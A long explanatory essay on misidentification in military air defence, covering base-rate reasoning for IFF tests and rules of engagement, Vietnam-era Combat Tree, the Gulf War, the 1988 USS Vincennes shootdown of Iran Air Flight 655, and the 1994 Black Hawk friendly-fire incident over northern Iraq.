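chance that a silent aircraft is hostile = silent enemies ÷ (silent enemies + silent friends) = 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 1/3

The transponders in this example work 98 per cent of the time, but a crew that fired at every silent aircraft would hit two friends for each enemy. The table shows how this ratio changes with the mix of aircraft and the share of friends that fail to reply.

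| Friends per enemy | Friends that fail to reply | Silent friends per enemy | Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.02 | 98% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 83% |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 33% |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 5% |

The first row resembles the war NATO expected to fight against the Warsaw Pact, with large air forces on both sides. The later rows are closer to the wars the United States has fought since, in which most of the aircraft overhead were its own. The Office likewise noted that where America has overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is likely to be friendly, so its silence will probably not justify firing.

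Civilian traffic makes a silent aircraft less likely to be hostile. If the third row also included five airliners for every enemy, the silent group would contain one enemy, two friends and five airliners, and the chance would fall to one in eight.

### Adding a second test

The usual remedy is to look for evidence that the aircraft is an enemy. Methods that need no help from the target are called non-cooperative. One is to detect radio and radar signals typical of an enemy type. Another is to measure how the spinning blades inside a jet engine shift the frequency of reflected radar waves, because the pattern is characteristic of the engine. Airborne radar can also sometimes track an aircraft from the moment it leaves an enemy airfield, although it may lose the track behind a mountain or confuse the aircraft with another nearby.

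Suppose that a test of this kind, given only to silent aircraft, correctly flags every enemy and wrongly flags 2 per cent of friends. There are two silent friends for each enemy, so if the test's errors are unrelated to the reasons for silence, it flags 0.04 friends per enemy. The chance that an aircraft failing both tests is hostile is then 1 ÷ 1.04, or about 96 per cent, up from one in three after the first test alone.

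The improvement depends on the errors being independent. In the example, the second test wrongly flags two of every 100 friends. If those are the same two that failed to reply, both remain after the second test, and the chance is still one in three. If only one of them is, the chance is 50 per cent. The relevant figure is therefore the second test's error rate among friends that are already silent, and testers have to switch some transponders off to measure it. A manufacturer would probably measure the error rate across all friendly aircraft, which doesn't show whether the errors are independent.

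The tests' errors are likely to overlap somewhat, because one fault can affect several tests. In the Office's example, two tests each misidentify about 10 per cent of friends, and together they would misidentify about 1 per cent if their errors were independent. The Office notes in a footnote that they might not be, because battle damage could both change an aircraft's signature and disable its transponder. An electrical failure could disable a pilot's transponder, voice radio and navigation equipment, so that the aircraft fails to reply, does not respond to warnings and strays off its route. An observer might count these as three separate signs of an enemy, even though the same failure caused them all.

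Members of a coalition may also fly the same types of aircraft as the enemy. In 1991 France was fighting Iraq, and both flew some of the same French-made aircraft. An allied aircraft of one of these types could fail a test based on aircraft type, and it would also fail the IFF test if it lacked a compatible transponder. Engine analysis has a similar weakness because it identifies the engine, not the aircraft. The Boeing 757 airliner and the American C-17 military transport, for example, use the same engine.

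The Office's figure of 1 per cent is a share of friendly aircraft, so with 100 friends per enemy, about half the aircraft that failed both tests would be friendly. The chapter also reports that on test ranges a few per cent of targets identified as hostile turned out to be friendly, but that result depends on the mix of aircraft on the range. Suppose the figure was 3 per cent, with equal numbers of friends and enemies and every enemy identified. With 100 friends per enemy, the same equipment would wrongly identify about three friends as hostile for each enemy, so about three-quarters of its hostile identifications would be mistakes. The Office warned that in a lopsided war even a small error rate could make losses to friendly fire as high as losses to the enemy.

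### How rules of engagement set the threshold

As with the rocket launchers, whether a one-in-three chance is enough to fire depends on how much harm each mistake would do. *Avoiding Fratricide* compares defending an aircraft carrier with defending a large area of Europe. A carrier is a single, extremely valuable target, and one attacker that gets through could disable it. During hostilities, the US Navy therefore assumed that an aircraft approaching the carrier was hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least no threat. Fighters defending Europe would have had missiles and more fighters behind them to meet any intruder that got past. Their rules required them to treat an unknown aircraft as possibly friendly until positive evidence showed otherwise.

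If *p* is the chance that the aircraft is hostile, *E* the harm from letting an enemy through, and *F* the harm from shooting down a friend, then firing does less expected harm than waiting when *p* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*E* + *F*). If losing the carrier would be 20 times as bad as losing a friendly aircraft, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If an intruder over a defended area would do only a tenth as much harm as a mistaken shot, the threshold is about 91 per cent. These weights are invented, but they show how silence alone could be enough for a carrier's defenders while a fighter pilot over land needs both tests. The decision also depends on the law, which protects an airliner even when firing would be safer for the ship.

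Each rule requires different equipment. A Navy pilot returning to the carrier needs a dependable way to prove that the aircraft is friendly, so the Navy concentrated on transponders. A pilot defending an area already assumes that an unknown aircraft may be friendly, so a better transponder adds little, and the pilot could fire only with a way to recognise enemies.

Commanders can also set rules by location. Surface-to-air missile crews typically guarded strips of airspace closed to friendly aircraft and treated anything that entered as hostile, so position served as the proxy. Friendly aircraft crossed through undefended corridors, which commanders had to move frequently because the enemy could discover them by watching the aircraft that used them.

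Crews do not apply these thresholds as consistently as the rules imply. In training, gunners who had just come under simulated air attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. Crews with the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors, probably because they could not engage a jet until it was very close. The Office also describes an informal rule called "guilt by association", under which aircraft flying with a known enemy count as enemies. The rule usually works, but a friendly fighter chasing an enemy would look much like one flying with it.

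### Vietnam and the rule of the eye

American fighters over North Vietnam carried the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that could hit targets more than ten miles away, much farther than a pilot could recognise an aircraft. *The Shootdown of Trigger 4* (Harmer and Anderegg, 2001) recounts that crews soon found such shots were often more dangerous to other Americans than to the enemy. Air Force and Navy crews went back to identifying targets by eye.

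Identifying an aircraft by eye was more reliable than relying on its failure to answer an IFF signal, but it gave up most of the missile's range. General William Momyer, who commanded the Seventh Air Force from 1966 to 1968, said the Americans had "forfeited" the advantage of detecting a North Vietnamese MiG fighter at 30 to 35 miles, according to *Against the MiGs in Vietnam*. Closing to within a few miles gave the MiG's pilot time to see the American crew and attack first, and the crew might end up too close for a Sparrow missile to work well. The full effect is hard to measure because there is little record of the shots crews didn't take.

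By 1972 a few Air Force F-4 fighters carried equipment nicknamed Combat Tree, which could trigger the beacons that MiGs used to show their own radar controllers where they were. The replies gave the Americans a positive sign of an enemy at long range. American pilots had switched off their own transponders because they feared the enemy would trigger them in the same way.

A crew with a Combat Tree reading could fire without visual identification only if they were also certain that no friendly aircraft was in front of them, because a MiG's beacon did not rule out an American aircraft nearby. It was hard to be certain because Navy and Air Force fighters entered from different directions, groups of aircraft used different radio frequencies, and bad weather often separated flights.

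On 29 July 1972, north-east of Hanoi, the leader of Cadillac, a flight of four F-4s, used Combat Tree to track a group of MiGs until they were about ten miles away, then locked on with radar. Just then another Cadillac pilot reported being hit, and in the confusion the leader lost the target. While trying to find the group again, his weapons officer unknowingly locked on to a different one. The leader asked a controller on the USS *Biddle* whether the target was hostile, and the controller said it was. Another Cadillac pilot saw a MiG ahead. The leader fired two Sparrows and destroyed an aircraft that neither he nor his weapons officer saw.

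At about the same time, another American F-4, Trigger 4, went down in flames nearby. Some pilots suspected that Cadillac's leader had shot it down. In the 1990s an Air Force Reserve colonel judged this "highly probable" from circumstantial evidence. Trigger 4's pilot, who had survived captivity in Hanoi, asked the Air Force to investigate. Harmer and Anderegg's team synchronised cockpit recordings from five aircraft, questioned participants and consulted declassified intelligence. They concluded that the Sparrows had hit a MiG and that another MiG had shot down Trigger 4. They never found the film of the leader's radar screen, which might have shown the Combat Tree identifications.

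The identification was correct, but the process behind it was unreliable. The crew got a good reading from one group of aircraft and then fired at another, a failure of what Sari calls individuation. The target was still correct because the second group was also hostile, and because the controller and a pilot's visual sighting provided the evidence that the first reading could not.

### Two requirements in the Gulf War

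By 1991 coalition fighters could fire at long range on unseen aircraft under a rule much like the two-test calculation. The target had to give no friendly reply, and there had to be a positive sign that it was an enemy. Fighters without the equipment to detect such a sign relied on others for it, often controllers aboard an airborne radar aircraft.

Requiring both reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Engine analysis, for example, works only from certain angles, so it may fail to identify an enemy when it matters. If the second test recognises 80 per cent of enemies instead of all of them, with the other figures unchanged, the chance that a flagged aircraft is hostile falls only from 96 to 95 per cent. But crews let one enemy in five escape, and they may never learn that they did.

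Critics said something like this happened early in the war, when strict identification rules allegedly prevented an attack on an Iraqi fighter that then shot down an American jet. When the Office wrote, the Pentagon was unsure but thought a surface-to-air missile had destroyed the jet. Later American intelligence work pointed to an Iraqi MiG-25.

The Army's Patriot missile batteries, which generally took orders from the Air Force, were under a stricter rule. The Air Force wanted positive hostile identification. Patriot crews could not obtain this with their own equipment, and in a large battle the data networks could be too busy to deliver it from higher command in time. Commanders kept Patriot on permanent hold against aircraft, though not against Iraq's Scud missiles. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft, despite numerous violations of the Army's air defence areas, but it also contributed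 essentially nothing to defence against enemy aircraft. If crews had treated everything in those areas as hostile, they might have shot down some of the intruders.

### How much friendly fire is misidentification

Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the Gulf War (24 per cent) and injured 72 of the 467 wounded (15 per cent). Military writers had commonly put the historical figure at 2 per cent, so the war seemed exceptionally bad.

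The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the old figure was wrong, and that friendly fire's share was far higher in the few cases where someone had examined casualties closely. A doctor recorded every casualty in his battalion in New Georgia and Burma during the Second World War, and his data show that friendly fire caused 13 per cent of deaths under the Army's later definition. Friendly fire accounted for 24 per cent of the almost one hundred autopsied deaths from the fighting on Bougainville. In a large survey of casualties in Vietnam, four types of weapon that were almost certainly in American or allied hands caused 11 per cent of the casualties. That figure excludes anyone hit by friendly weapons of other types.

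Counts of friendly-fire deaths in earlier wars were too low, partly for lack of evidence. In 1991 only American tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which leave a detectable trace, so investigators could tell when an American tank had hit an American vehicle. The percentage also depends on what the deaths are compared with. Some officers preferred to compare the 35 friendly-fire deaths with the 20,000 or more Iraqi dead rather than with the 148 American deaths, which made the share much smaller. The Office thought a comparison with enemy losses suited a war for survival, where relative losses help decide the winner. It preferred the share of a country's own casualties for a war whose outcome is hardly in doubt.

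Better identification would have prevented only some of these deaths. The report cites an Army analysis of 58 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, all involving weapons aimed directly at a visible target. The analysis attributed 45 per cent to poor coordination, 26 per cent to misidentification and 19 per cent to inexperience; the causes of the rest were unknown. A RAND study of mock battles at the Army's National Training Center examined 18 cases in which a vehicle "killed" a friendly one. In half of them, knowing where a neighbouring unit was would have been enough to prevent the error. Only a sixth, in which the victim was close to opposing forces, required an IFF device.

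Such percentages are hard to use, because most incidents have several causes and removing any one of them may prevent the shot. *Avoiding Fratricide* notes that the makers of a navigation system and of an identification system might each truthfully claim to prevent 75 per cent of incidents. In one computer simulation of land combat, either perfect knowledge of where everyone was or perfect IFF was enough to eliminate friendly fire.

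The Pentagon's list of 1991 incidents contains many cases of tanks firing on other American vehicles and of aircraft hitting troops on the ground, but none of one aircraft shooting down another. That is consistent with the strict air rules having worked, although Iraq's air force flew little, so there were few enemy aircraft for which a friendly one could be mistaken. The Office opposed tightening the rules without limit. It drew a curve in which stricter measures reduce deaths from friendly fire but eventually increase deaths from enemy fire by more, so total deaths are lowest at an intermediate level of strictness. The curve has no numbers, and its lowest point would presumably differ from war to war.

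### Hostile act and hostile intent

Once American commanders have declared an enemy force hostile, their crews may attack its members on identification alone. In peacetime, or near someone else's war, there may be no such declaration, and crews then rely on self-defence. American rules of engagement allow self-defence in response to a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force, or to hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force. Both are defined by conduct rather than nationality.

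The observations that indicate a hostile act are a missile launch, a falling bomb or gunfire. These nearly define the category, since an aircraft that shoots at a column has used force against it, whoever owns the aircraft. During the Second World War, American A-36s attacked an American armoured column in Sicily. The tank crews correctly recognised the aircraft as friendly and lit yellow smoke, the agreed signal for friendly armour. When the attacks continued, the crews fired back and brought one down. The pilot landed by parachute and, according to General Omar Bradley, had not known what the yellow smoke meant.

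Hostile intent is harder to establish, because crews cannot observe a pilot's plans and have to infer them from behaviour that usually also has an innocent explanation.

| What the crew observes | Why it suggests an attack | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft flies towards the ship | An attacker usually has to close the distance | The ship lies under an air route |
| It does not answer radio warnings | The pilot may be hiding something | Military fighters mainly use UHF radio and airliners VHF, so the pilot may not hear |
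| Its targeting radar locks on | Some missiles need this before launch | The pilot is identifying the ship, or trying to intimidate its crew |
| It flies close to a known enemy | They may be attacking together | A friendly fighter is chasing the enemy |

Several of these signs together are stronger evidence than one if they meet the same independence condition as in the two-test calculation. An airliner on a route over the ship will approach it, and will also fail to respond to warnings if its crew is not listening on the right frequency.

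The base rate is also unfavourable in limited wars, where identification for self-defence is most difficult because airliners and merchant ships have every right to be nearby. A May 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article on rules of engagement quotes the late international lawyer D. P. O'Connell, who held that neutral traffic's right to use the high seas is "especially rigid" in such wars.

*Avoiding Fratricide* charts how confident a shooter needs to be before firing. Someone who feels safe waits until almost certain that the target is an enemy, while someone who feels in immediate danger may fire unless almost certain that it is not. Flying towards a ship therefore makes an aircraft look more hostile and also lowers the certainty that the crew demands before firing.

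## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an aircraft flying towards it over the Strait of Hormuz. The crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter about to attack. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died.

The case is unusually well documented. The ship's combat system, Aegis, linked its radar to computers, displays and missiles, and it taped the radar data and most of the operators' actions at their consoles. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the tapes with the crew's recollections. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, ran its own investigation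 but relied heavily on Fogarty's evidence for events aboard the ship. Iran objected to this in its *Memorial* (1990), a pleading to the International Court of Justice, but also quoted ICAO's report there at length.

### Seven minutes

In 1988 the US Navy was escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS *Stark* with two missiles in May 1987, killing 37 of the crew, and the US then revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Shortly before the July incident, Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. US intelligence warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

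At about 9:45 local time on 3 July, the *Vincennes*'s helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired on it. The cruiser and a frigate, the USS *Elmer Montgomery*, approached the boats and opened fire at 10:13. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. The *Vincennes*'s radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy".

By 10:20 the aircraft was 34 miles away and had climbed past 6,000 feet. The identification supervisor, who interrogated transponders, announced a military code and a possible F-14. A minute later the ship's senior air-defence officer told the task force commander that the *Vincennes* intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Around the same time another officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning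 a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this.

Rogers did not fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected no fighter radar. At about 15 miles, a petty officer began reporting over the internal network that the aircraft was descending. Rogers had known of it for less than four minutes when he gave the order to fire, 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The missiles hit the aircraft 8 miles from the ship, 32 seconds after its pilot had signed off from Bandar Abbas with "thank you, good day". It was at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

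### What the crew believed and what the tapes showed

Rogers and his officers gave more than a dozen reasons for thinking the aircraft hostile. The table compares five of them with the record.

| Sign | What the crew believed | What the record showed | How often an airliner would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from Bandar Abbas | An aircraft leaving a military airfield during a battle was probably part of it | It did take off there | Always, if its flight began there; the timetable listed ten civilian departures that day |
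| Military transponder code | It was sending Mode 2, code 1100, which the ship associated with Iranian F-14s | Only Mode 3, code 6760, throughout the flight | Practically never; Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode 2 |
| Descent | It was diving towards the ship | A continuous climb | Rarely so soon after take-off |
| Silence | The pilot was ignoring warnings | No reply to five warnings on a military frequency and four on the civilian distress frequency | Probably often, though nobody had measured it |
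| Position in the air corridor | It was three or four miles off the centreline, which airliners normally followed | 3.37 miles off, in a corridor 20 miles wide | Unknown, but airliners could fly up to ten miles off |

The mistakes also shaped the first public account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft had been diving, was flying at more than 500 miles an hour and was outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three.

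### The false code and the false descent

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. The identification supervisor's indicator interrogated transponders inside a small area called a range gate. Selecting Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas placed the gate over the airfield. The gate did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. That morning a layer of air near the sea was trapping radio signals and carrying them unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have replied. Its code would then have appeared on the supervisor's indicator while Flight 655's symbol moved towards the ship.

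The tapes support part of this explanation. They show how long the supervisor kept the airliner selected but contain no Mode 2 reply from it, so Fogarty had to infer the source of the reported reply from the settings and the weather. Iran's lawyers called the reply "alleged".

The false descent is harder to explain. The petty officer who reported it had a console that showed the aircraft's altitude rising. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have called out the distance, which was falling by about six miles a minute, and that others took it for altitude. He might also have confused the two numbers. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet near the end. According to Fogarty, one of them was recalling the reading from 33 seconds after the missiles struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

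A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The *Vincennes* first assigned the airliner track number 4474, while the USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, had entered it as 4131. Aegis switched to the *Sides*'s number and then reused 4474 for an American naval aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway reconstructed this sequence and suggested that crew members who asked for an update on 4474 received data about the naval aircraft instead. Jeffrey Ding discusses the theory in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents.

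Fogarty denied that any crossover of tracks had occurred, but his finding that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 does not rule out confusion over 4474. His timeline records an operator selecting 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the target's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner was flying at about 380.

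The same timeline weakens the theory as an explanation for the last reports of a descent. The system dropped number 4474 forty seconds after the operator selected it, before the petty officer began making those reports. However, one operator remembered noticing a descent earlier, when the aircraft was between 20 and 25 miles away, so the reused number could still have started the mistake.

### Accurate signs that proved little

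The crew was right about which airfield the aircraft had left, its failure to answer radio warnings and its position in the corridor. All three could easily be true of an airliner, so they did little to help the crew tell whether the aircraft was military.

Officers on the *Vincennes* consulted a timetable that listed Flight 655 for 9:50. Crowe, who reviewed Fogarty's report, counted the late departure as a reason for suspicion. But the scheduled flight had not yet passed. As Iran pointed out, no other airliner was due to cross the Gulf from Bandar Abbas that morning, so the crew had reason to expect Flight 655 to come late.

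The pilot's silence was also weak evidence of an attack. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military frequency that civilian aircraft could not receive. The other four used the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor it. UPI (1988) reported that ICAO's investigators also thought he might not have been listening. Crowe called this negligent because a 1987 American notice had asked pilots in the Gulf to listen to that frequency, but negligence did not show that the pilot was attacking.

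Even a pilot who heard the warnings might not have realised they were meant for him. Most gave a course, a speed and a bearing from a ship whose position he did not know. ICAO found that only one warning identified Flight 655 specifically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. This was presumably the last warning, which came from the *Sides* and included the airliner's transponder code.

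Air corridors covered at least half of the Gulf, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along them. Flying in a corridor therefore did not prove that an aircraft was civilian, nor did flying a few miles off the centreline suggest that it was hostile. Speed was also a poor guide, because an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400.

The crew was also alarmed that the aircraft was heading straight for them. But the *Vincennes* had moved to within a mile of the corridor's centreline while fighting the gunboats, so almost any airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai would have approached it the same way.

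The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether accurate readings would have saved the flight. Crowe thought they probably would not have. He argued that without the false code, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact, assumed hostile, and that even at its true altitude it was low enough to attack. General George Crist, who headed CENTCOM, thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

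If Crowe was right, Rogers was justified in firing on signs that an ordinary airliner would produce. Crowe wrote that Rogers could suspect the aircraft of joining the gunboats' attack until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". This resembles the US Navy's wartime rule for aircraft approaching a carrier, but Rogers applied it under a civilian air route. A 1989 resolution by ICAO's council, printed in *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), attributed the loss to "events and errors in identification of the aircraft". That wording describes the false code and the false descent better than it describes a test that most airliners on the route would have failed.

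### How the battle changed expectations

The crew had some reason to think an aircraft from Bandar Abbas was more dangerous than usual. In April 1988, Iranian fighters had taken off from there during a battle with American ships. In the month before the incident, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. An Iranian patrol aircraft was also flying to the west, where it could have been passing the ship's position to an attacker.

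However, sixty-six airliners had used the corridor in about a month, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February. The number of challenges was a poor guide to what was flying overhead, because crews presumably did not challenge most aircraft they already recognised as airliners.

The effect of expectations on a sign can be worked out with odds:

odds of an attacker after the sign = odds before × (share of attackers that show it ÷ share of airliners that show it)

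Suppose that during the battle there was a one-in-ten chance that the aircraft was an attacker rather than an airliner. Its departure from Bandar Abbas would not change that chance if both kinds of aircraft always took off there. Suppose also that half of all attackers would show the military code. If the ship wrongly attached that code to only one airliner in 1,000, seeing it would raise the chance of an attacker to 98 per cent. If the range gate and the weather caused that error with one airliner in 20, the chance would be 53 per cent. On a quiet day, with a starting chance of one in 100 and the same error rate of one in 20, seeing the code would raise the chance to only 9 per cent.

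These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it was sensible to let the fighting affect the starting odds. The crew went wrong by letting it also affect how they read the altitude, because they then treated their expectation as new evidence. Crowe noted that three other crew members supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, but that they might not have reached it independently.

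### Stress and command

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to examine why the crew's memories differed from the tapes. The two proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts or rejects information that does not fit it. The petty officer had come to believe that the aircraft was an F-14. He told his superiors so again at every gap in the radio traffic, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The forward gun had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment to the floor.

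This explanation fits the false descent, because the correct altitude was available to the man who misreported it. It explains the military code less well, since even a calm operator who left the gate over the airfield could have received the wrong reply. The specialists also arrived after the hearings had closed, and almost any error made in battle can be attributed to stress. Ding notes that later studies emphasized information overload and awkward displays more than a shared bias.

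Command decisions also contributed to the shootdown. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a new position beside him, leaving a less experienced officer in the usual post. The senior officer then passed on the reports of a descent without checking the console in front of him. Crist sent him a letter of censure, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. That judgement does not settle whether Rogers should have checked the information or pursued gunboats under an air route.

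The crew of the *Sides* watched the same aircraft and saw its civilian code and its climb. Two of them recalled identifying it as a "Haj flight", the ships' nickname for the regular service, and reporting this to a superior, who did not remember hearing it. Their captain, Commander David Carlson, judged the aircraft no threat based on precedent, how close it would come to his ship, the F-14's ability to attack ships, and the lack of radar signals.

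Iran wrote that the *Sides* had correctly recognised an airliner, but most of Carlson's own reasons would also have applied to a real F-14. He seems to have considered what the aircraft could do to his ship as well as what type it was. The lack of radar signals reassured him, but Rogers eventually discounted it because an F-14 could fly with its radar off.

The *Sides* had also locked its fire-control radar on to the aircraft, which did not react. Carlson found this very unusual. Airliners normally have no equipment to detect such a radar, so the lack of reaction was one of the few signs that might have distinguished an airliner from a fighter.

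The comparison is imperfect because the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, the aircraft was not flying straight at it, and its operators had not seen the false code. But it does show that a crew could read the altitude and civilian code correctly at the time. In a 1989 article, Carlson blamed the temperament aboard the *Vincennes*, writing that restraint "was not her long suit". However, Rogers held his fire at 20 miles, when he already had permission to shoot, which suggests he was not simply looking for a target.

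### The design of Aegis

Ding traces the errors to the development of Aegis in the 1970s. Its contractor, RCA, used a waterfall process, in which developers fix the requirements first and then design, build and test the system in sequence. Users try the system only late in the process, when changes are expensive. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such systems, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He recalled "literally screaming" at his boss about it. He said the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

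Without that indicator, operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and work out in their heads or on paper whether an aircraft was climbing. Later tests were also unrealistic because crews could often tell when a simulated attack was coming and from which direction, so they got little practice at picking out a threat among ordinary traffic.

Fogarty found that Aegis had "functioned as designed". Ding responds that software can meet its specification and still fail the people who use it. The official inquiry provides some of the best evidence for this. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the range gate follow the selected aircraft, and reconsidering the large displays, which could not show altitude. Crowe suggested an indicator for "ascending" or "descending", much like the one Jaffe had wanted. Dotterway's theory points to another design fault, the lack of an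 alert when Aegis changed a track number.

Ding tests this account against two established theories of accidents. According to the first, accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, and the reused track number looks like the kind of freak interaction this theory predicts. Ding argues that designers could have foreseen the risk and added an alert. The second theory emphasises experienced crews and a culture of safety. Ding accepts that the *Vincennes*'s operators had little experience using Aegis under stress, but argues that even an excellent crew might have struggled with Aegis's displays.

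There is less reason to blame the waterfall process than the displays. According to Jaffe, someone with combat experience identified the problem early and his employer overruled him, which could also have happened under a more flexible process. Better displays would probably have prevented the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending, and a moving gate might have prevented the crew from assigning it the wrong identification code. But even with both changes, the crew would still have seen an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield approaching the ship without answering its radio warnings.

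Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but some of his other proposals would have made the signs more informative. He wanted warnings to quote the aircraft's transponder code and its position relative to a landmark, so that a pilot would know which aircraft the warning was for. He also wanted the United States to tell Iran that US ships would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf harmless only above 25,000 feet, with exceptions for helicopters and small aircraft that announced themselves by radio. Flight 655 had clearance to climb to 14,000 feet. Crist rejected the message, saying that ICAO was already handling the appropriate parts.

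## The Black Hawk shootdown over northern Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather over northern Iraq, the pilots of two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters after flying past them and mistaking them for Iraqi Hinds. Unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, who fired at a radar contact, these pilots had seen their targets. All 26 people aboard the helicopters died, including American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives.

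Everyone involved was part of Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition effort to protect Kurds in northern Iraq after the Gulf War. Its fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. An AWACS, a radar aircraft carrying a team of controllers, directed air traffic from over Turkey.

An Air Force accident board investigated for six weeks. Congress later asked its General Accounting Office to review the board's work, and the resulting report, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), corrected several points. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reconstructed the case in *Engineering a Safer World*. Scott Snook, an Army officer who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, gave the best-known explanation in *Friendly Fire*.

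### The flight schedule

Each day Air Force planners issued a list of the next day's flights, so that fighter pilots would know which friendly aircraft to expect. The list for 14 April included Black Hawks but gave their times as "as required", because Army crews rarely knew their route until they reached Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq. The timeline strapped to the F-15 pilots' knees showed no helicopters and listed their own flight as the first into the zone, in line with a standing order that no coalition aircraft enter before fighters had searched it.

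The Army had an official exemption from that order for its frequent runs to Zakhu, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots. On 14 April the helicopters were going much farther, to the town of Irbil. The operation's commanding general had approved the trip the day before, but his staff did not pass the route to the Air Force planners. Leveson notes that F-16 pilots did receive helicopter flight times, which their squadron's staff collected because the F-16s sometimes flew low enough to risk a collision. The F-15 squadron across the street normally flew high, and its staff did not ask for the flight times.

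The lead pilot checked for changes to the flight schedule after starting his engines and again before entering the zone, and heard of none. But the schedule was already incomplete. A helicopter's absence from it meant that the planners had no times for the flight, so the omission was a poor guide to whether the helicopter was in the air.

### The transponder codes

Coalition aircraft were supposed to send Mode 1 code 42 outside the zone and code 52 inside it. The Black Hawks kept sending 42 inside the zone. According to Snook's research, which Leveson summarises, the Army had for at least two years received an electronic copy of the daily order that matched the Air Force's except that it omitted code 52.

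The president of the accident board concluded that the wrong code had kept a Mode 1 reply off the F-15s' screens. GAO disagreed. An Air Force task force had found that, with the settings the lead pilot described for two of his attempts, his screen should have shown any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. The AWACS was receiving both Mode 1 and Mode 2 replies from the helicopters at the time.

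The encrypted Mode 4 check should have provided stronger evidence. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said that his first attempt had produced a friendly Mode 4 reply. Nine days later he told the board that the reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to a quirk of his equipment. He saw no further friendly replies. Investigators tested the interrogators and what remained of the helicopters' transponders, but neither the board nor GAO could explain the missing replies.

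The brief reply was better evidence of identity than the silence that followed, because an Iraqi helicopter had no obvious way to produce even one second of a valid encrypted reply, while mountains could easily interrupt a reply from a friendly helicopter. The pilot may have been right that his equipment had malfunctioned, but that would also have been a reason to distrust the lack of further replies.

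### The control crew

The AWACS crew's job was to tell fighters which contacts were friendly. Its screens combined radar and transponder signals with labels operators added. The Black Hawk pilots had checked in by radio, and a controller had labelled their track. When they left Zakhu, they reported they were heading for "Lima", the code name for Irbil. The controller did not know what the code name meant and assumed the helicopters would stay near the border.

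The helicopters' signals faded as they entered the mountains. The computer kept moving their label at the last known speed and direction. A surveillance officer placed an arrow on the senior director's screen to draw attention to the helicopters' last position. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. One minute after the F-15s entered the zone, the controller deleted the label.

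The lead pilot soon reported a slow, low contact 40 nautical miles away. A controller answered "clean there", meaning that his screen showed nothing at that location. When the pilot reported the contact again at about 20 miles, a controller answered "hits there", which confirmed a radar return. The phrase for a friendly aircraft would have been "paint there". By then the AWACS was receiving increasingly frequent transponder replies from the helicopters, but nobody connected them with the pilot's contact. The pilots heard no warning because no controller had matched the contact to a known flight, but they could naturally have concluded that the crew knew of no friendly helicopters nearby.

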